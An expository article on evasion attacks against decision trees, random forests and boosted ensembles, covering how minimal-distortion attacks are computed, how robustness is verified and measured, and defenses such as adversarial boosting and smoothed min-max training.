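# Training decision trees and tree ensembles to resist evasion attacks

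## Decision trees, forests and boosting, and how inputs are altered to evade them

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of threshold tests, each on a single feature, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Practitioners usually combine many trees into an ensemble, most often a random forest or a gradient-boosted model. Such ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data (rows of records, columns of measurements) and for security tasks such as fraud detection and malware classification. In security tasks, attackers want the model to misclassify their inputs. A spammer, for example, can reword a message, and the prediction flips if the new wording moves a few features across the right thresholds.

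In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. Trees trained in the ordinary way are easy to evade, even when they make almost no mistakes on unaltered inputs. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to build resistance into the ordinary tree-growing algorithm by changing the training data, the rule for choosing thresholds, the loss, or the shape of the ensemble.

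### Growing a single tree

Take a node that holds $n$ training points. A candidate split consists of a feature $j$ and a threshold $t$: points with $x_j \le t$ go left, the others go right. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user-guide page of a Python library for machine learning, gives the usual rule. The learner takes the split with the lowest weighted impurity,

$$\frac{n_L}{n}H(L) + \frac{n_R}{n}H(R),$$

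where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of points on each side and $H$ measures how mixed the classes are. A common choice for $H$ is the Gini impurity,

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

with $p_k$ the share of the node's points that belong to class $k$. It is 0 when all points share one class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

For example, suppose a node holds ten points, five of each class, so that its impurity is 0.5. Some threshold puts four points of class A and one of class B on the left, and the reverse on the right. Each side then has impurity $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and so does the weighted sum. The learner computes this weighted sum for every feature and every useful threshold, keeps the best split, and repeats the procedure on each side until the tree reaches a depth limit or the nodes hold too few points. This search is greedy because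 the learner never goes back to revise a split. Finding the best whole tree is NP-complete, and in practice too slow for all but small problems.

The formula depends only on which side of the threshold a point falls, so a training point 0.001 from it counts as much as one 0.4 away. This does little harm to ordinary accuracy, but it causes much of the vulnerability to evasion.

### Forests and boosting

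A random forest reduces the errors of single trees by combining the votes of many different trees. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew each tree without pruning on a bootstrap sample (a random draw with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the training points) and allowed only a small random group of features at each node. He bounded the forest's error by $\bar\rho(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $s$ is the strength of the trees, meaning the average lead of the correct class over the most popular wrong class in the vote, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but it explains the use of random features, which lower the correlation without reducing strength much. On a letter-recognition data set, the individual trees misclassified 19.8% of cases and the forest 3.5%.

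Boosting builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the sum of those before it. The best-known implementation is XGBoost, and Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used it. At each round the ensemble already has a prediction $\hat y_i$ for every training point, and the learner looks for a new tree $f$ that minimises

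$$\sum_i l(y_i,\ \hat y_i + f(x_i)) + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $l$ is the loss, $T$ the number of leaves, $w$ the vector of leaf values, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the penalty on large trees. Chen and Guestrin replace the loss with its second-order approximation. Let $g_i$ and $h_i$ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction $\hat y_i$. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

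$$\sum_i \left[g_i f(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i f(x_i)^2\right] + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

All points in a leaf receive the same value, so each leaf contributes a simple quadratic. Write $G$ and $H$ for the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over the leaf (this $H$ is not the impurity). The best leaf value is $-G/(H+\lambda)$, and with that value the leaf takes $\tfrac{1}{2}q$ off the objective, where $q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, at a cost of $\gamma$ for being one more leaf. Chen and Guestrin therefore score a split by how much more the two children take off than the unsplit leaf did:

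$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q_L + q_R - q_P) - \gamma.$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ use the sums over the left and right children, and $q_P$ uses the sums over the parent, which is the leaf before the split.

For the ten points from before, with logistic loss and a starting prediction of 0 (a probability of one half), every $g_i$ is $-0.5$ or $+0.5$, depending on the class, and every $h_i$ is 0.25. The split that leaves four points of one class and one of the other on each side gives $G_L = -1.5$, $G_R = 1.5$ and $H_L = H_R = 1.25$. With $\lambda = 1$, the gain is $1-\gamma$ and the two leaves get the values $+0.67$ and $-0.67$. The learner then multiplies the new tree's output by a small factor $\eta$, which leaves later trees room to improve the model, and starts the next round without changing the existing trees.

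The gain replaces the Gini impurity as the score of a split, but it also ignores how far points lie from the threshold, since its sums depend only on which side each point falls. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that trained forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model, a collection of trees whose leaf values add up to a score. An attack method designed for one therefore works on the other.

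### Evasion and the perturbation set

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, set out the attacker's problem as a search for the nearest input with a different label. Given an input $x$ and a classifier $c$, the attacker looks for the $x'$ that minimises a distance $d(x,x')$ subject to $c(x') \ne c(x)$. The distance at the solution is the minimal distortion of $x$. They worked with four distances:

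- L0 counts the features that change, however large the change.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one feature.

The smallest successful attack under L0 alters a few features drastically, while under L∞ it tends to alter many features slightly. With yes/no features, most of the differences between norms disappear, because L1 and L2 rank attacks in the same order as L0 and every successful attack has an L∞ distance of 1.

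A defender needs to fix in advance what the attacker can do. The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of an input that the defender assumes the attacker can produce. Much of the work on trees uses a box around the input,

$$B_\epsilon(x) = [x_1-\epsilon,\ x_1+\epsilon]\times\dots\times[x_d-\epsilon,\ x_d+\epsilon],$$

where the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to each feature. If all features run from 0 to 1, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker shift every feature at once by a tenth of its range. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that the box suits trees because each test involves one feature, so that for a split on feature $j$ only the interval $x_j \pm \epsilon$ matters. (The first author is Hongge Chen, not the Tianqi Chen of XGBoost.) The box does treat all features and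 both directions as equally easy to change, which is a crude picture of, say, a fraudster who can hide income but cannot invent a credit history.

Chen and colleagues use ten points in two dimensions to show how ignoring the box of allowed changes can lead to a poor split. A horizontal split, on the second feature, classifies eight of the ten correctly, so its clean accuracy (the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right) is 0.8. But every point lies within $\epsilon$ of the line, so the attacker can push each of the eight across it and leave the two misclassified points in place. The adversarial accuracy, the share that stays correct under every allowed change, is therefore 0. A vertical split on the first feature gets only seven points right, but all seven are farther than $\epsilon$ from the line, so its accuracy is 0.7 with or without an attacker. A learner that scores splits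 by their accuracy on the unaltered points chooses the horizontal one. The example is constructed, and how often this choice arises in real data is an empirical question.

The same idea for a whole model is a min-max problem. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta(\epsilon)} L(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\ y_i),$$

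where $\theta$ stands for everything the learner can choose about the model $f$, and $\Delta(\epsilon)$ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum gives each training point the change $\delta$ that hurts most, and the outer minimum looks for the model that does best when every point has been hit in this way. With $\epsilon = 0$ the problem reduces to ordinary training.

The literature on trees also uses "robust" to mean things other than resistance to evasion. Breiman described forests as relatively robust to outliers and noise, by which he meant bad records in the training data, such as wrong labels. In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad records before training. In an evasion attack, the training data can be clean, and the attacker changes only the input to the trained model. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that "robust boosting" in older papers means either resistance to outliers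 or a large functional margin, which is the score the ensemble gives to the correct class. Evasion depends instead on the geometric margin, the distance from the input to the nearest place where the prediction changes. A boosted model can give a training point a very high score even if the point is right next to a threshold beyond which the score reverses.

### Why the neural-network recipe does not carry over

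The most popular defense for neural networks is adversarial training, which approximately solves the inner maximum at each update and trains on the resulting input. It uses gradients twice. The trainer first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The trainer then computes the derivative with respect to the weights and moves them to lower the loss on the altered input.

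Neither step works on a tree. Its output is constant between thresholds, so the derivative with respect to the input is zero there, and at a threshold the output jumps and has no derivative. The tree's parameters include which feature each node tests and how the branches are arranged, and no small step leads from a test on one feature to a test on another. Chen and Guestrin give this as the reason XGBoost adds trees one at a time instead of optimising the whole ensemble together. The $g_i$ and $h_i$ of boosting don't help either, because they are derivatives with respect to the prediction. They show how the ensemble's score for a point should move, but not which feature an attacker would change.

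The lack of gradients gives trees little protection, though Chen and colleagues remark that it might lead people to think trees are safer than neural networks. An attacker can search through thresholds and leaves directly, and for ensembles of moderate size a solver can find the exact minimal distortion. The min-max objective does not require gradients, so it also applies to trees. The difficulty is computing or bounding the inner maximum without gradients, quickly enough to repeat for every candidate split.

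### How brittle ordinary tree ensembles are

Kantchelian and colleagues measured the problem in 2016 on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell a 2 from a 6, with 11,876 training images, 1,990 test images and 784 grey-scale pixels as features. They trained seven models and tuned each directly on the test set to get the best version of every model type, so the error rates below are somewhat optimistic.

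| Model | Settings | Test error | Search for evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | C = 0.5 | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | C = 0.2 | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees, depth 4, η = 0.02 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Maximum over linear classifiers | 30 per class | 0.20% | exact |
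| Neural network | three hidden layers (60, 60, 30) | 0.25% | approximate |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | γ = 0.04, C = 1 | 0.25% | approximate |

They then took 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and, for each model and each of the four distances, looked for the smallest change that flipped the label. The forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to evade under every distance, and negligible changes were enough under L1 and L2. The support vector machine appeared hardest to evade, and the neural network was about as hard to evade as the maximum over linear classifiers. Plain logistic regression made at least six times as many errors as the tree ensembles on unaltered images but was still harder to evade, so low test error did not indicate robustness here. One explanation at the time was that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave almost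 linearly around each input, but the tree ensembles were easier to fool even though they are highly nonlinear.

The comparison is not quite even. An exact search finds the true minimal distortion, while an approximate search can miss a smaller change, so the neural network and the support vector machine may be weaker than they looked. This doesn't rescue the trees, because they also lost to the three models on which the search was exact. A more serious limit is that all of this comes from one easy task with two classes. (The paper goes on to try a defense that adds evading examples during boosting.)

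In 2019, Chen and colleagues retrained boosted trees on the same two digits, with the same number of trees, depth and shrinkage, and got 99.8% clean accuracy. The average minimal L∞ distortion over 100 test images was 0.064, so a shift of about 6% of the grey scale per pixel was typically enough to change the prediction. For ordinary boosted trees on tabular data, the average was 0.034 on cod-rna, which has eight features, and about six times as large, 0.201, on a small breast-cancer data set, although clean accuracy was almost the same (96.5% and 96.4%).

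## How the robustness of a tree model is measured

An average minimal distortion, such as the 0.034 for ordinary boosted trees on cod-rna, is one of several measures of robustness. Different measures can rank the same two models differently, and computing an exact value can take very long for a model with many trees.

### Distortion, adversarial accuracy and the curve that connects them

Let $r(x)$ be the minimal distortion of a test input $x$, with $r(x)=0$ if the model already misclassifies $x$. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs with $r(x)>0$, and adversarial accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share with $r(x)>\epsilon$. A plot of adversarial accuracy against $\epsilon$ starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. If some features are harder for the attacker to change than others, the horizontal axis can show the attacker's total budget instead.

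The mean minimal distortion over $m$ test inputs is the area under this curve:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i) = \int_0^\infty \text{AdvAcc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

The mean therefore adds up performance at every radius, including radii far beyond what a real attacker could manage. Evaluators often leave out the inputs the model misclassifies, which amounts to dividing the area by the clean accuracy, so a model that makes many mistakes can still have a high mean.

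For example, suppose two models both classify ten test inputs correctly. Model A has a minimal distortion of 0.05 on five of the inputs and 0.45 on the other five. Model B has a minimal distortion of 0.15 on all ten.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean minimal distortion | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

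Model A is better than model B by mean distortion, worse at a radius of 0.1, and better again at 0.2. The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model against L0 attacks, it became easier to evade than the original under L1, L2 and L∞.

Computing $r(x)$ often takes too long, but a verification method can still prove for some inputs that no change within $\epsilon$ alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method finds such a proof. It is never higher than the adversarial accuracy, and with a crude method it can be much lower.

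### Exact checking of a single tree

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in feature space, because every test on the way down cuts off one side of one feature's range. To find the minimal distortion, a program computes the distance from the input to the box of every leaf that predicts another class, and takes the smallest. If the leaf's box covers the interval $(l_j, r_j]$ on feature $j$, the change needed on that feature is

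$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_j < x_j \le r_j\\ x_j - r_j & \text{if } x_j > r_j\\ l_j - x_j & \text{if } x_j \le l_j,\end{cases}$$

and under L∞ the distance to the leaf is the largest $\delta_j$.

A small tree from *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure. The root tests $x_1 \le 10$. On the left, the tree predicts +1 if $x_2 \le 5$ and −1 otherwise. On the right, it predicts +1 if $x_2 \le 8$ and −1 otherwise. The input (12, 7) goes right and gets +1. An attacker must lower $x_1$ by 2 to reach the −1 leaf on the left, or raise $x_2$ by just over 1 to reach the −1 leaf on the right. The minimal distortion is therefore 1 (strictly, the lower limit of the successful changes), so the prediction is safe at $\epsilon = 0.75$.

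*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that one pass through a tree is enough to measure its robustness, so the time grows linearly with the number of nodes.

### Why ensembles are hard to check

In an ensemble, the attacker wants to change the sum of the trees' outputs, and a single input must reach the chosen leaf in every tree. If one tree tests $x_1 \le 0.5$ and another tests $x_1 \le 0.6$, no input can go left in the first and right in the second. There may therefore be no input that reaches the worst leaf of every tree, and the number of leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.

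Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations. For a list of $m$ clauses, they build an ensemble of $m$ trees, one per clause, in which $x_i > 0.5$ means that variable $i$ is true. In each tree, the one path that makes the clause false ends in a leaf with the value $-m$, and every other leaf has the value 1. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives the ensemble a score of $m$. If any clause is false, the score is at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether the ensemble can produce a positive score could therefore always solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

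This is a worst-case result, and some ensembles are easy to check. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the exact effect of the worst L∞ attack on $T$ boosted stumps (trees with a single split) in $O(T\log T)$ time per input. Under L∞, changing one feature doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the others, so a program can treat each feature separately. Under norms such as L1 and L2, the features share one limit on the total change, and Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that the hardness results then extend to stumps. They instead train ensembles whose structure makes checking easy.

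### The integer program

For ordinary ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues express the attacker's problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Their toy example is a single tree whose root tests $x_0 < 2$. If that is true, the tree tests $x_0 < 1$ and returns −2 for yes and +1 for no. Otherwise it tests $x_1 < 1$ and returns −1 for yes and +2 for no. The input $(0, 3)$ gets −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least 0.

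A binary variable $p$ records whether each test is true, and a variable $l$ between 0 and 1 marks whether each leaf is the active one. Under L0 the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & 1 - p_1 + p_2\\
\text{s.t. } & p_1 \le p_0\\
& l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1\\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1-(l_3+l_4)\\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1-l_2\\
& l_3 \le p_2 \le 1-l_4\\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint holds because any $x_0$ below 1 is also below 2. The next four ensure that exactly one leaf is active and that it is consistent with the tests on its path, and the last requires the prediction to change. The objective counts changed features, adding 1 if $x_0$ is no longer below 1 and 1 if $x_1$ falls below 1.

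The minimum objective value is 1. The attacker can raise $x_0$ to 1, which activates the +1 leaf, or to 2, which activates the +2 leaf. Both options change one feature, so their L0 distance is the same. With squared L2 distance, the objective becomes $4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2$, and its values for the two options are 1 and 4. For L∞, the program has one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to any feature, and the solver minimises that variable.

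In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but identical tests in different trees share one $p$, and the order constraints link tests on the same feature. The shared variables and order constraints rule out inconsistent combinations of leaves. The size of the program grows linearly with the size of the model, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

### Faster bounds

Chen and colleagues trade exactness for speed. Their method first fixes $\epsilon$ and discards every leaf whose box does not touch the box around the input. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the remaining leaves, with an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group has a common point (this does not hold for all shapes, such as discs). So a set of leaves, one from each tree, is reachable exactly when every two of them are connected,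 which makes the set a clique. Exact verification then means finding the clique whose leaf values have the highest sum in favour of the wrong class.

With $K$ trees of at most $n$ leaves each over $d$ features, checking robustness exactly takes $O((2Kn)^d)$ time, which is polynomial if $d$ is fixed. In practice, this bound is useful only when there are very few features. For 100 trees with 50 leaves each and eight features, the formula gives $10^{32}$.

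A quick bound ignores the edges and adds up the highest reachable leaf value in each tree. If that sum is too low to flip the prediction, no attack within $\epsilon$ exists. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, suppose an input with $x_1 = 0.55$ belongs to the negative class and $\epsilon = 0.1$. One tree gives +1 if $x_1 \le 0.5$ and −2 otherwise, and another gives +1 if $x_1 > 0.6$ and −2 otherwise. The quick bound is +2, so it doesn't rule out an attack. But no single input reaches both +1 leaves, so the highest score an attacker can achieve is −1.

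To tighten the bound, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. They list all overlapping pairs (or triples, or quadruples) of leaves, treat each as a new leaf whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum, and apply the quick bound to the merged trees. In the example, one merge gives the exact −1. They can repeat the merging until one group remains, which gives the exact answer, or stop at any level with a valid bound. A binary search over $\epsilon$ then gives the largest radius the method can prove safe. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) treats the merging step, rather than the graph, as the main contribution.

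Chen and colleagues compared this lower bound for ordinary boosted trees with the exact value from the integer program and with the upper bound from an attack that only queries the model's predictions. Each figure below is an average L∞ distance on features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Lower bound | Exact | Attack | Time per input, bound | Time per input, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
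| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.585 s | 23 s |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.404 s | 47 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.29 s | 68 min |

The exact HIGGS figures come from 50 inputs and the others from 500. Across all nine data sets, the lower bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact value. Letting the binary variables take fractional values, an obvious shortcut, took about as long as the exact program and gave much looser bounds, for example 0.016 on the two digits.

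### What a failed attack does not prove

An approximate search can miss an input change that causes a misclassification, so accuracy against a particular attack is only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound.

On webspam, the attack's average distortion was about 35 times the exact one, so an evaluator who relied on the attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Even an exact solver gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion if it runs out of time. For Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model, the solver was still searching after a day, and they reported the best solution it had found after an hour.

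### The perturbation set may not match the attacker

Measured robustness also depends on the chosen radius $\epsilon$. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that, as far as they know, earlier work chose it arbitrarily for each data set, and they propose a way to choose it automatically. Scaling matters as much as the radius, because rescaling a feature and its thresholds together changes the measured distortion but not the tree's predictions. If incomes run from 0 to 1,000,000 and the evaluator maps them to the range from 0 to 1, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets an attacker misstate income by up to 100,000. If removing one very rich person lowers the maximum to 200,000, the same $\epsilon$ allows only 20,000.

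These distances work badly for categorical features. Gerlach and colleagues turn categories into ordered numbers, and they acknowledge that this puts some categories farther apart than others. With single, married, divorced and widowed coded as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a radius of 0.35 allows a change from single to married but not from single to widowed, and it also includes values that match no category. Using a yes/no feature for each category removes the arbitrary order, but the modeled attacker may then be able to turn on two categories at once. Kantchelian and colleagues can rule this out with a constraint in their integer program. If $p_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, requiring $\sum_i p_i = K-1$ forces exactly one of the $K$ features to be on.

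A box in feature space contains points that no real file or transaction could produce. For example, a program must still run after the attacker edits it, and a customer's foreign payments cannot exceed their total payments. Simonetto, in a doctoral thesis with the bank BGL BNP Paribas as a partner, argues that an altered example must satisfy such domain constraints to occur in reality, and proposes three attack algorithms that respect them. A box without constraints can make a model look weaker than it is, but it can also make the model look stronger, because a real attacker may be able to change one feature by far more than $\epsilon$.

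### Stability without accuracy

Calzavara and colleagues distinguish stability from robustness in *Beyond Robustness*. A model is stable on an input if no allowed change alters its prediction, and it is robust if the prediction is also correct. A model that always predicts the same class is stable on every input and has infinite minimal distortion, because no change alters its prediction.

Gerlach and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same under attack, and the attacker's success rate as one minus the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. Taken literally, the first definition also counts wrong predictions that stay the same, so a constant model with 90% clean accuracy would have an adversarial accuracy of 100%, and the attacker would have a success rate of −11%.

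Counting only correct predictions doesn't fully solve the problem when one class is rare. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that approves everything has 99% clean accuracy and 99% adversarial accuracy at every radius but catches no fraud. An evaluator can notice this by comparing adversarial accuracy with the majority class's share of the data, or by reporting it separately for fraudulent transactions, which are the ones someone has a reason to disguise.

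Calzavara and colleagues also object that robustness depends on which test inputs lie near a threshold. They draw two similar test sets of ten points for the small tree above. The tree's clean accuracy is 0.9 on both, but its robustness is 0.7 on one and 0.4 on the other. Their alternative measure, resilience, also requires the model to be stable on every point in a neighbourhood of the test input. It is 0.4 on both sets. Ten points exaggerate the effect, and a larger test set would reduce the part due to chance. It would not help if the whole set differed from the inputs the model later receives.

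### Can more training data make trees less robust?

Lindqvist (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Decision Trees and a Symmetry Defense*, argues that minimal distortion may be an inadequate definition of robustness, because it assumes attacks mostly succeed and because the distortion of boosted trees can fall when they are trained on more samples, even ordinary ones. By this measure, training a model on less data could make it "more robust".

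Both objections grew out of a defense that Lindqvist (2023) tested on nine data sets in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*. The defender trains the model on the original samples and on inverted copies, in which each feature value $a$ becomes $1-a$, and at test time inverts every input before classifying it. An attacker who doesn't know this searches for a change that fools the model on the uninverted input, but the model often still classifies the inverted version correctly. On images of two handwritten digits, one such attack, HopSkipJump, evaded the ordinary model on every image, with an average distortion of 0.131. The defended model still classified 91.5% of the altered images correctly.

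This protection depends on secrecy. A tree ensemble that first inverts its input is equivalent to another tree ensemble with mirrored thresholds, so an attacker who knows about the inversion can attack that one. When Lindqvist ran the attacks without the inversion step, three of the six still evaded the model on every input that it had classified correctly. Against informed attackers, Lindqvist uses two symmetries, inversion and horizontal flipping, and assigns a label when at least two of the four versions of the image agree. On a data set of clothing images, this method was up to 95 points more accurate on altered images than undefended models. But the attackers in that test start from one of the four versions, which seems easier to resist than a search against the vote as a whole. Tabular data also have no equivalent of a flip.

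The same experiments show that average distortion can mislead when some attacks fail. The 8.5% of altered digits that still fooled the defended model had an average distortion of 0.007, nearly twenty times smaller than for the ordinary model. The defended model looks much worse by this measure, even though far fewer attacks worked, because the average covers only successful attacks. The exact minimal distortion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack, and it is finite for every model that predicts more than one class somewhere in the range of allowed inputs.

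The evidence on added data is weaker. Lindqvist argues that more samples lead to more splits, which cut the space into smaller regions and bring thresholds closer to the inputs. The number of splits did rise by roughly 50% to 100% on every data set except HIGGS, which already has 10.5 million samples. Gerlach and colleagues similarly found that attacks on random forests with deeper trees needed a smaller radius for the same success on their larger data sets. But inverted copies are unusual training data. In a diabetes data set, they turn a diabetic patient with high blood sugar into one with low blood sugar and the same label, so the learner needs extra splits to fit the contradictions. The average distortion under the integer program also rose on three of the nine data sets for L∞, but generally fell under the other attacks.

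Even if the effect holds for ordinary data, it doesn't follow that people should train on less. A learner that sees samples of only one class produces a constant model, which has infinite distortion but is useless. Mean distortion should therefore be reported with clean accuracy, whereas adversarial accuracy at a fixed radius already counts mistakes on clean samples. Lindqvist's 2023 accuracies can't show whether adversarial accuracy at a fixed radius also falls, because the attacks had no size limit. A direct test would train on random subsets of increasing size and compute the exact adversarial accuracy of each model at the same radius.

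## Adding altered examples to the training data

A defender can alter copies of training points as an attacker would, keep their correct labels, and train on the original and altered points together. The splitting rule stays the same, so this works with existing packages such as XGBoost and scikit-learn. How much it helps depends on which altered examples the defender adds and which ones an attacker can still find. It is unclear whether adding unaltered samples makes trees easier to evade.

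### Adversarial boosting

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues added altered examples during boosting, a method they call adversarial boosting. Each round has four steps:

1. For every original training point $x$ with label $y$ (+1 or −1), search for the altered version $x^*$ with the lowest margin $y f(x^*)$ under the current ensemble $f$, among all versions that differ from $x$ in at most $B$ features.
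2. Add every $x^*$ to the original training data, with the label of the point it came from.
3. Fit the next tree to the enlarged data in the usual way.
4. Discard the altered examples and start the next round.

The search in step 1 runs for every training point in every round, so it has to be fast. It greedily makes the most damaging change to a single feature, then the next most damaging one, up to $B$ changes. Finding the best single change by trying a value on each side of every threshold and recomputing the whole prediction each time takes too long with thousands of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues instead walk down each tree once and record, for each leaf, which new value of one feature would lead there. They abandon a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features.

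The toy tree from the integer program gives the input $(0, 3)$ a score of −2. The program finds the changes to $x_0$ that lead to the +1 and +2 leaves and records that they raise the score by 3 and 4. It skips the −1 leaf because reaching it requires changing both features. With many trees, the program adds up each new value's effects across all of them and picks the value with the largest total.

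The greedy search can miss the worst attack. If two changes hurt the model only in combination, neither looks useful alone, and the search may never try the pair.

To train a model to tell a 2 from a 6, Kantchelian and colleagues set $B$ to 28 of the 784 pixels, too few to make one digit look like the other to a person. Over 1,000 rounds the program generated more than 11 million altered images, although the learner never trained on more than 24,000 images at a time. The trees needed a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. The hardened model misclassified four of the 1,990 test images (0.20%) and the ordinary one misclassified five (0.25%). The defense therefore did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images here, but the difference is too small to count as an improvement.

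The hardened model resisted L0 attacks better than the support vector machine, which had been the hardest model to evade. But it became easier to evade under the other three distances. Chen and colleagues cite this result when they call the defense "not very effective".

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The ordinary model's distortions are exact, but the solver ran out of time on the hardened model, so that model's true distortions may be lower than reported, but not higher. Lower values would make the losses under L1, L2 and L∞ larger and the gain under L0 smaller. The solver also started from the solution of the same greedy search that had produced the training examples.

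### Why the resistance did not carry over

The altered images had large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to all of them. So the added data did not push the thresholds away from the usual pixel values, and the deeper trees had room for more thresholds that a small shift could cross. This plausibly explains the losses under the other distances, but Kantchelian and colleagues did not test it. They also left open whether the method works on other data sets.

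Even when the defender and the attacker use the same perturbation set, adding one altered copy of each training point doesn't cover every change the attacker can make. Suppose the attacker can change a feature by up to 0.1, a training point has the value 0.30, and the current ensemble has a harmful threshold at 0.35. The search adds a copy just beyond it, at 0.36. If the points of the other class start at 0.40, the next tree can split at 0.38 and still classify the point, its copy and the other class correctly. The attacker can then cross the new threshold by moving the point to 0.39.

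The search may find this new attack in the next round, but boosting never revises a finished tree. The learner has no attacks to train the first tree on, because the ensemble is still constant and no change to an input can change its output. The learner fits the tenth tree to attacks on the first nine, and cannot adjust it when the search finds an attack that exploits it in round 500. Later trees can only outweigh the early ones, and each adds thresholds that the attacker can try to cross.

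### A smooth maximum over a finite set of changes

Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, avoid the gaps by training on all the changes an attacker can make instead of one per point. There seem to be infinitely many, but a tree can tell only finitely many apart. The learner takes its thresholds from the values in the training data. If a feature has the observed values $v_1 < \dots < v_k$, these cut its range into the intervals

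$$(-\infty, v_1],\ (v_1, v_2],\ \dots,\ (v_{k-1}, v_k],\ (v_k, \infty).$$

Two inputs whose features all fall in the same intervals take the same path through every tree the learner could build. The defender therefore needs only one representative from each combination of intervals that the attacker can reach. These representatives form a finite set, $\hat A(x)$.

The remaining problem is the maximum in the min-max objective, which has no derivative where the worst version switches from one to another. Calzavara and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and minimise

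$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{z \in \hat A(x_i)} e^{\,l(y_i,\, f(z))}.$$

For three versions of a point with losses 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the smooth maximum is 2.27, compared with a true maximum of 2.0 and an average of 0.77. Boosting needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of each version. By the chain rule, this is the ordinary derivative multiplied by the weight

$$w_z = \frac{e^{\,l_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\,l_{z'}}},$$

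where $l_z$ is the loss on version $z$. In the example, the weights are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.76, so the next tree mostly works on the worst version. If the largest loss is 0.7 instead of 2.0, its weight is only 0.46. The approximation is therefore closer to an average when the losses are similar, as they are in the first round, when every version has the same loss.

The weights for one training point always sum to 1, however many altered versions it has, whereas adversarial boosting counts each altered copy as a full extra example. If the attacker has a reason to alter only one class, these extra copies shift the balance between the classes.

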